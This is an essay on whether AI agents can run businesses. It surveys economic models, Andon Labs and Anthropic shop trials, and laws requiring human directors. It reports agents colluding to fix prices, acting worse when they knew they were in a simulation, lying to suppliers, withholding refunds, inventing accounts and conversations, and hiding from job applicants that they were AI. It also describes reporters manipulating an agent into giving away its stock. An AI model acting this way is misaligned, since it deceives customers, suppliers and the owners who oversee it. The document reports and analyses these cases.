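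He expected an AI that could do most human work to improve itself far beyond human level before it had time to push people out of the economy. It wouldn't need to earn money, because it could design its own technology and rearrange matter as it liked. If its makers had built it well, people would live happily. If not, it would use people's atoms for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". Either way, people wouldn't be looking for work as janitors, and the AI would have little use for a company.

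Yudkowsky deferred to the economist Robin Hanson about a world in which machine intelligence slowly passes the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. In Hanson's analysis, machines first raise wages by making people more productive, and later lower them by taking over their jobs. The Moon comparison is therefore more a prediction about sudden self-improvement than a criticism of economic reasoning. It also doesn't cover the case Byrnes imagines with "Everything, Inc.," in which a superintelligence's owner tells it to make money through ordinary companies.

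### A model in which the usual conclusion fails

A sympathetic reader asked Kulveit for examples of models whose conclusions fail once AIs are consumers or can influence what people want. The reader didn't think either possibility undercut the predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. Kulveit named papers by Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell and said their central assumptions were very unlikely to hold. This doesn't quite answer the question, because an assumption can be wrong without changing the result.

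In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) come closer to an answer with the model of self-copying machines mentioned earlier. They start with a standard economy in which people own all the firms and the electricity, and firms maximise profit. Each firm has one machine and chooses how much electricity to use. The machine's software then determines how much of the output goes to new machines and how much to goods for people.

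For example, suppose each machine produces three units of output, and building a new machine takes one unit. One unit goes to replacing the machine, and the other two become goods for people. A small error in copying the software then produces a machine that puts 1.01 units into new machines. If nothing limited its growth, it would have about 21,000 descendants after 1,000 generations, while an ordinary machine would still have one.

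If buyers could see exactly how each machine worked, the market would solve this problem. The price of faulty machines would fall, firms would use them less and they would eventually disappear. But Ely and Szentes think buyers would more realistically see only a noisy measure of a machine's output. A smaller fault gives a machine less of an advantage but is also harder to detect. For tiny faults, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. So unless the measurement is perfect, some fault is small enough to spread, which is why the only stable outcome is one in which people consume nothing.

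Here no AI owns property, wants anything or breaks a law, and every firm still belongs to a person. Economists normally expect competition between such firms to be efficient. It fails here because copying and inspection are imperfect, not because of AI consumers or altered tastes, so this case doesn't address the reader's exact question. But it shows that human ownership and the profit motive don't guarantee that firms serve people.

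However, the theorem gives no timescale for the collapse, and a very small advantage would spread slowly. The model also has no government or inspector who could scrap faulty machines, though people would surely demand one as the shops emptied.

### Other work that drops the usual assumptions

Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the central example of an economist who doesn't make these mistakes. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, his slides for a 2019 seminar, Korinek described conventional economics as "anthropocentric" because it treats people as agents and machines as objects. He analysed both in the same way and argued that a "machine-only" economy was feasible. Economists could therefore have read a version of Kulveit's point about consumers seven years before he made it.

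Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, re-examines the theorem that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. This theorem matters for plans to share the gains from AI. Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs if some AIs are too capable for institutions to check. Several correspond to Kulveit's worries. Institutions must have settled whose welfare counts, nobody may manipulate people's wants after wealth has been redistributed, and there must be rules for AIs that copy, merge or rewrite themselves.

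Another condition concerns rights that no amount of money can replace. If running her own bakery is such a right for the founder, a government has to protect it directly rather than compensate her for losing it. Perrier claims that this way of proving that markets succeed would fail without the seven conditions, but not that markets themselves would fail. A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), covers the theorem that fails for Ely and Szentes. The theorem still holds if every AI is a tool and the other standard assumptions are met, which is more or less what Kulveit accuses economists of taking for granted.

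*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models people, weaker AIs and superintelligent AIs dealing with one another, and finds no equilibrium in which the superintelligent AIs bring economic benefit to the rest. This contradicts the usual expectation that everyone gains from trade with a more productive partner. Human firms might then keep trading with one another, as in the separate human economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, provided that they kept their land and energy. The result is hard to apply to an obedient superintelligence, since its owner could presumably tell it to help.

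Some experimental evidence also suggests that AIs can behave like participants in an economy. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), researchers gave AI agents limited resources and made them need energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things, exchanged resources, temporarily supported each other and negotiated over opportunities. But the researchers had built the scarcity into the environment, and Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave. The agents may have been imitating their training data. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether current models have stable preferences.

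Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, discusses preferences without a formal model. She argues that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it had created, so prices and sales would be a less reliable measure of whether people were better off. An AI-run bakery might outsell every human-run one because its bread was better, or because it had taught its customers to crave sugar. We couldn't tell which from sales figures alone, and a human baker could lose her shop either way.

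### Whether the dispute is really about superintelligence

Some of Byrnes's readers thought he had misdiagnosed the disagreement. One said that economists, like most academics, doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. The same reader added that a growing number of economists study transformative AI. Another thought economists leave out AIs that start companies or launch coups because they don't expect AI to have such abilities, not because they confuse it with a machine tool.

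Byrnes answered that the next decade can't be the whole issue. He argued that people who study the climate routinely discuss 2050 and 2100, and that anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as central to their view of the future. He objects to economists who never consider AGI, or who assume without saying so that AI will stay much as it is, but not to those who say AGI would have extraordinary effects and don't expect it soon. Two economists who commented on his post said his complaint matched their experience with colleagues. They may not be typical, since they were reading a forum about AI risk.

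An economist who replied to Kulveit said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to accepted models are much easier to publish. If so, the published literature may understate how many economists doubt the standard assumptions.

The critics' case is strongest against predictions about the world after superintelligence that rely on a model that treats AI as a tool. It is weaker against the main results about wages, because dropping the usual assumptions would probably not restore human workers' share of income. Most of the changes Kulveit describes would also make it harder for people to keep running firms. Dropping the assumptions would weaken the more hopeful predictions more, such as that people could live on the profits of AI or keep small businesses because they enjoyed them.

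Kulveit asks economists who model this future to say whether AIs are agents, how AI consumption works, whether AIs own capital and what the system of government is. Restrepo answers the first three fairly clearly, since people in his model own the compute and receive the income from it. But neither he nor Imas and colleagues describe a government that could still enforce a baker's lease against a superintelligence or its owners.

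## Trials and early cases of AI-run businesses

A few companies have begun to test whether current AI systems can run a business well. Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023. It has put AI agents in charge of simulated vending machines, then real ones, and, in 2026, a gift shop and a café.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how these trials look. Its main business is testing new models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. On its recruitment page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls its first vending machine "a huge hit". A thriving shop would support that promise, but an alarming failure would also help the company by showing why models need testing. However, the company publishes many unflattering results,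 and reporters have visited its shops and seen the sales figures.

### Simulated vending machines

A vending machine business is simple. The owner buys stock, sets prices and pays the bills, and a language model can do any of these tasks once. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can keep doing them coherently for months.

In the second version, an agent runs a simulated business for a year. It manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs. One model trusted its suppliers so much that it paid $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes this version among its benchmarks.

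The score has no maximum. Andon Labs says a superintelligent AI could in theory make almost unlimited money, for instance by finding suppliers of extremely valuable goods. But the programmers' rules determine what the simulated customers buy, so a very high score might come from a loophole in those rules that wouldn't exist in a real market.

Andon Labs also runs the Arena, a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. When they learned that their machines would share a busy San Francisco street, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. All three competitors were AIs, so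 the contest doesn't show whether a competent person would have earned more.

More ruthless models do not always make more money. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still earned disappointing scores, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that these models knew they were in a simulation, and they behaved worse in the Arena than when they played alone. An Andon Labs co-founder doubts that this is harmless. People can bluff at poker without cheating their customers, but it is less clear that a model reliably distinguishes a simulation from the real thing. The cartels may also weaken the argument that competition would force owners to hand control to AI. If AI managers can fix prices by email, an owner who keeps her human manager may face less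 pressure to replace him, while her customers pay more.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to move the test into Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month, according to The Decoder. The agent decided what to stock and what to charge, searched the web, kept notes, and messaged customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

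Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. The agent was good at finding suppliers, including two that sold a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for dangerous items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which employees ordered as a joke and the agent priced without checking their cost.

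Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then insisted it had visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team, and it recovered only after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what caused this.

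Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with AI agents making all the business decisions for the machines. The machines had made no meaningful profit, even though people intervened regularly.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, improved its web search and gave it software for tracking customers. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which Anthropic's staff described as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. The checks led to higher prices, longer waits and more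 realistic promises.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Cash cut discounts by about 80 per cent and halved the number of free items. But it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message about revenue targets, it misstated the remaining gap by $63.55. On some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

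Anthropic blames this partly on Cash and Claudius being the same model and sharing the same weaknesses. For the same reason, Catalini, Hui and Wu doubted that one AI could check another. A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods. It was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, since the tools and instructions changed at the same time. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for bargains, though those who still tried often succeeded. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which was well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted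 without evidence that an employee called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and people had to restore Cash to the post.

*The Wall Street Journal* then tried the system with customers from outside Anthropic. Its reporters talked the machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic had invited them to try to break both the first and the second set-up. A system that can serve honest customers at a profit but loses everything to a determined cheat isn't yet ready to serve the public, though Andon Labs opened an AI-run shop on a city street a few months later.

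### A gift shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, with the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves.

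Luna did a lot of the work of opening a shop. It found decorators online, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, though it didn't always tell them it was an AI. When one apologised for not being able to see her interviewer's face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna was less good at choosing what to sell. A *New York Times* reporter found no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a great many candles (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026). Luna projected a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

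The founders were not always so cautious. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying on 22 April that "now she is making a profit". The next day Bloomberg put the shop's losses at about $13,000, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Perhaps Backlund meant that Luna sold goods for more than it paid for them, which would be an improvement on the tungsten cubes, and was not counting rent.

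After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. The AI itself had cost about another $20,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, but it averaged roughly $130.

The true loss is probably greater than the missing $40,000. That money and $20,000 of income covered about $60,000 of spending. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would take $37,500 of that and the AI $20,000, leaving only $2,500 for wages, stock and decoration. Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs from another account, unless its landlord has charged less rent.

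A human manager might have failed there too. Many new shops lose money, and there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. But some of Luna's decisions were plainly bad. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and it made customers buy things by speaking to it on a telephone, even though a clerk was at the counter. An SFGate reporter who asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, was told that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

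### How far the AI is in charge

Luna was a lenient boss that gave time off generously and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In August it dismissed a worker for the first time, someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a lateness policy, forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted.

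Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, relayed Andon Labs' claim that no human makes the decisions in its businesses. That seems too strong. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, and it has stepped in several times when Luna, the AI manager, overlooked labour law. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp any decision. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI worked through a checklist. He calls Luna a decent manager, but if it sends him to the stockroom, he may stay where he is to watch the shop. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster.

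*On Running a Real Business*, the shop's own account, distinguishes the decisions Luna makes from those it takes to a human "Board". Luna wrote the account in the first person after 13 days. Human companies normally have boards that approve large decisions, so this alone doesn't make the shop human-run. But nobody outside Andon Labs can easily tell how often the board would have to intervene to keep the shop legal and open. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any purpose beyond marketing the start-up. If marketing is its only purpose, Andon Labs has less reason than an ordinary owner to close the shop or replace its manager, however much money the shop loses.

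Luna also took over fewer of the six roles in a business than the publicity suggests. It does most of a manager's work, but Andon Labs decided to open a shop, rented the premises and put up the money, so people were the founders, owners and employers.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a second business in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, this time with Google's Gemini as the manager, named Mona. The baristas are human. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The paperwork was among the things Mona did best, although Narayanan expects institutions to slow AI down and permits are a good example of how they might.

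Mona was bad at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the Hall of Shame.

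Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. She explained in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, that when one of the agent's own orders drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, and it had less than $5,000 left of an initial budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setting up, so the founders hoped the figures would improve, but by November they hadn't. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

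| Trial | AI manager | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in 2025 | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Second half of 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Claude | First five months, from April 2026 | About $20,000 in sales; budget down by almost $40,000 |
| Andon Café | Gemini | Mid-April to November 2026 | Still no profit |

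The AI's cost is a problem partly because of its limited ability and partly because the shops are so small. Deciding how much bread to order takes about as much computing for ten customers as for a thousand. Luna costs about $48,000 a year at its present rate, which is a lot for one quiet shop but very little for a chain of 800. It is therefore unusually hard for an AI manager to pay for itself in these shops, even if they are easy to manage.

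### Which failures later systems overcame

Claudius, Anthropic's first AI shopkeeper, lost the most money by selling below cost, but it mostly stopped once it could see what it had paid. The AI managers of 2026 don't seem to have repeated its false claims about wearing a blazer and visiting a home in person. They also took on work that Claudius never attempted, such as negotiating contracts, hiring people and getting permits.

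The agents still forget things that a human shopkeeper would easily remember. Claudius abolished its discounts and then brought them back, Luna lost its own lateness policy, and Mona forgot what it had ordered. The agents also keep breaking laws that nobody has pointed out to them, as with the onion contract and Luna's staff rotas.

AI systems have made the least progress in judging what a business needs. Backlund said that Luna could do each task in running a shop, but that making a profit might take "something more strategic". This fits Narayanan's account of systems that score well on separate tasks but can't yet work unsupervised where mistakes matter.

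Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its mistakes because it was trained to be helpful and so behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Training a model to be tougher might raise profits, but it could also make the model harder for an owner to trust. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson likes Luna's kindness to its staff and notes that more ruthless models have made more money in tests. In simulations, one agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

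None of these failures is good evidence that people would still run businesses after superintelligence. A system that forgets its own orders is not superintelligent, so its losses reflect the limits of current AI, which could take a long or short time to overcome. Claudius went from hopeless to passable within a year, partly through simple improvements such as showing it what things cost. Engineers can also work directly on bad stock control, since they can see when it happens. The doubts about honesty are more relevant to superintelligence, because a more capable system could still pursue the wrong goal and would be better at concealing it.

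### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on computer-based projects, which are closer to their usual work than running a shop. Human freelancers have already completed the projects for money, and they include architecture, animation and game development. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

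That result predates the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to how much freelance work agents can do now. It is more useful as a warning that high scores on other benchmarks may not carry over to freelance work, since the same agents scored far higher on tests of coding and reasoning. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent could run a business, because the client in each project has already decided what she wants and written it down. A person who runs a business also has to find the client and work out what to offer her.

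### Ordinary firms that use agents

Far more companies give AI agents some of the work than put one in charge. In Kropp's *The Employees Problem*, a founder describes building a start-up with AI agents as the staff. He had expected that an engineer would have to build the first version step by step with an agent, but changed his mind when an agent acting as product manager wrote the full specification. The planned price was $49 a month, just above the estimated cost of the computing. A human still runs this business. The case shows that one person can start a company without a conventional team, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone will buy the product.

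In the wider economy, demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work is steady or rising, according to Imas and colleagues. If AI agents were already replacing managers in large numbers, demand should be falling. But demand might rise for a while and then fall, as wages do in some models of automation.

The most striking figures come from AI developers or companies close to them. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner, whose software company Anthropic had bought the year before, reported that AI agents had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully. Porting means rewriting an existing program to work in a new setting. The old program shows what the new one should do, so people can compare the two without reading every line, but a new business has no earlier version to compare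 against.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. People supervise the work that Claude leads. Even so, this role is close to the team-leader authority that Narayanan said would change his views, though leading a research task needn't include control over large sums of money, which he also mentioned.

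Surveys of ordinary companies show much less dramatic results. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. These figures rely on answers from managers, some of whom may not know how much the agents have saved. Competitors may also adopt the same tools and pass the savings on to customers, in which case agents could change how firms work without raising their profits.

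The flat figure could equally reflect the delay that Narayanan expects, with companies adding agents to old procedures as factory owners once added electric motors. Either way, large firms are delegating tasks and keeping their managers, so their earnings don't yet show what would happen to an owner who handed over the whole business.

In *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026), security specialist Daniel Miessler said that companies have never wanted to pay people and now have a way to stop. He expects a few exceptional managers to outlast everyone else and then perhaps become obsolete too. Imas agreed it was "trivially true" that a business would prefer to need no workers, but answered that if nobody worked, nobody could buy the products. Although that is a problem for the whole economy, it wouldn't stop a single owner from replacing her manager,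 who buys very little of what she sells.

### From a small shop to a new industry

If Luna's successor makes a large profit next year, it would show that an AI can run a kind of business that people have run for centuries, with wholesalers, tills and leases already in place and thousands of books on how to do it. A profitable gift shop would hardly test Byrnes's argument about Amazon, which was that Bezos was valuable because he worked out how to do things nobody had done before.

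Small shops also give a manager unusually quick feedback. An AI that overprices a book can find out within a week, change the price and try again. Someone who founds a new industry may wait ten years to learn whether she was right, and by then she can't go back and try a different idea. Developers can train a system on millions of simulated sales, but they have only a few hundred cases of new industries to learn from, each of them different. A superintelligence might still be able to found a new industry, as some people have with much less data, but a good record in retail wouldn't be much reason to expect it.

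A better test would let the AI decide what business to start. The AI would receive money but no premises, product or customers, and would have to cover all its costs, including computing and any help from people. It would compete with founders who use AI themselves, as Cotra pointed out. If it repeatedly found opportunities those founders had missed, Byrnes's picture would look much more likely, even before superintelligence.

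In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which anyone can hand a business to AI agents with their own email, telephone and bank account. Andon Labs claims that Pion can run any company fully autonomously, but it is still a research preview with a waiting list. If many people use it, there could be hundreds of cases of AI-run businesses instead of a handful. These would be informative only if the owners also reported which businesses failed and how often they had to step in.

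## Laws that require people at the head of a company

Delaware, where many large American companies register, and the United Kingdom both require human directors, though with more exceptions than one might expect. An AI that ran a bakery chain perfectly could still not sit on its board in either place. But these rules apply only to the post of director, one of the six roles in a business, and they mostly don't determine who decides what the bakeries sell.

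### What the statutes require

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Section 141(a) lets others manage the business under the board's direction. Directors can approve decisions in writing without meeting, and the law protects them if they rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff or outside experts. The sole director of a bakery chain could therefore meet the formal requirements with a few signatures a year, though she would still owe the company duties of care and loyalty.

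It is less clear how far the law would protect her if she relied on an AI. The statute covers advice from officers, employees and any "other person" with expert competence, and an AI is not a person. She might be safer if a human employee read the AI's report and presented it to her, even if he understood it no better than she did.

In the United Kingdom, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two. Under section 155, at least one director must be a natural person, meaning a human. Other companies can fill the remaining seats, but according to the Act's official note, one company can't be the sole director of another. The human director must be at least 16 but doesn't need to know the company's trade. The government can order a company without a human director to appoint one within one to three months, and courts can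 fine a company that ignores the order.

In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require every director to be human unless ministers made an exception. So far it is in force only for limited purposes. Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a law firm's guide, says companies may still serve as directors for now.

A company may be able to avoid Delaware's board requirement. Section 141(a) requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the company's founding certificate. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, tested this exception for *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) by registering BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate makes another company, BA 230 LLC, its manager instead of a board. Delaware accepted the registration, and LoPucki concluded that no human needs to take part in managing a Delaware corporation. A registration is weaker evidence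 than a court ruling, but the wording of the statute supports his conclusion.

### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already allows companies with no people in them at all. He first made the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are its "members". His later essay *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes four steps:

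1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers the system's equipment and intellectual property to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but nobody remains inside it who could overrule the software.

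Critics mainly dispute the last step. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern explains that more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. But an operating agreement can change or remove this limit. New York allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

Matt Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, replies that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so it stops being an LLC when the last member leaves. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for companies with no members. Scherer also thinks courts would reject such a strange result even if the statute's wording allowed it. Bayern doubts anyone would be in a position to challenge it. For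 example, a homeowner who sold her house to an LLC run by a robot could hardly expect a court to return the house and let her keep the money.

Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one. But a judge could still decide that these clauses exist to give a company time to find a new member, and that an unlimited period defeats that purpose. Bayern concedes in Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that "in law, everything is subject to dispute".

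He also suggests two ways to avoid the dispute. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If she also paid 20 of the 1,000 to vote against everything, at most 980 could agree, so the company would have many human members but they could not interfere with the software.

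LoPucki agrees that such companies are possible, but they alarm him. Bayern sees little extra danger, since a human owner can already let software decide everything. LoPucki answers that almost any human owner would refuse to do some things, if only for fear of prison, whereas an algorithm wouldn't. This is a good reason to want a person in the company even if she makes no decisions, because she could at least resign, go to the police or refuse to sign.

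### Bills that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have considered closing these routes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. It would also bar AI from owning property and make an AI's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from blaming a machine in court, according to Evans's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill had not left committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House's page *House Bill 469*.

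KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a similar bill in Missouri. In Oklahoma, the sponsor of a bill to ban AI personhood said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) adds that such measures have also passed or been proposed in Idaho, Utah, Washington and South Carolina. Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (2026) reports that the lawmaker wants to make sure people can't escape criminal responsibility by using AI.

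California's "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026" would regulate certain decisions rather than require a person to hold a particular post. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to "corroborate" its output. No other state has such a ban.

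| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Bar AI from posts as officer, director or manager, and from owning property | In a House committee, April 2026 | Ohio House |
| Missouri, Senate bill | Bar AI from posts as manager or director, and from owning property | In a Senate committee, March 2026 | KBIA |
| Oklahoma, House Bill 3546 | Deny AI legal personhood | Filed, January 2026 | Public Radio Tulsa |
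| Kentucky, planned bill | Stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability | Planned for the 2027 session | Buczek |
| California, Senate Bill 947 | Ban dismissals by AI alone | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's decision, 15 September 2026 | Tobey and colleagues |

A law that only denies AI personhood would do little against Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the software directs it. Ohio's bill goes further, but it defines an AI's owner as any person, corporation or other legal entity that controls the system. A memberless LLC could therefore be the owner of the AI that runs it, and victims could claim only what the LLC had. The bill lets courts hold the parties behind a company liable, for instance if someone deliberately gave it too little money to pay for damage, but a founder who left years ago may no longer count as one of them.

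The bill's definition of AI is also very broad. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told lawmakers that it would include spellcheck and satellite navigation. Claggett has promised to narrow it, but he will need to decide when software counts as a manager. Many bakeries run by people already use a program to draw up the bakers' rota, which is part of a manager's job.

Some critics think it is a mistake to keep AI out of company law. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps* argues that ruling out both personhood and liability for AI creates a worse problem than the one the bill is meant to solve. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own but that AIs openly run. It would own the computing capacity and other resources that its AIs need, so a court could take these away as a penalty. Arbel expects the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and therefore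 expects the company to respond rationally to the threat of liability. The A-corp would give victims someone to sue, but it would not keep people in management.

### Whether a nominal director defeats the law

Byrnes expects bans on AI-run companies to fail in practice, because a person can sign the papers while an AI makes the decisions. He also thinks AIs could run what are effectively companies without registering them. That would be difficult because, as LoPucki points out, software without a legal identity can't lease a shop, open a bank account or sue a supplier. Someone with legal standing has to do these things for it, and the law can set conditions on whoever does.

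Nominal directors are a more serious problem. People have long hired nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that others control. Under British law, a nominee has the same duties as any other director, including the duty to use her own judgment, so she can't excuse herself by saying that she followed instructions. A person whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director", and the *Companies Act 2006* treats shadow directors as officers for some offences.

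If an AI gives the instructions, the only person behind the nominee may be an owner who has never told her to do anything. LoPucki cites a German rule that could be adapted to hold that owner liable. Shareholders of a limited company who deliberately or through gross negligence let someone manage it who isn't allowed to be a director must pay the company for the resulting damage. Under a similar rule for AI, the owner of the bakery chain would have to pay if her unsupervised AI manager ruined it, and creditors might then recover some of their money.

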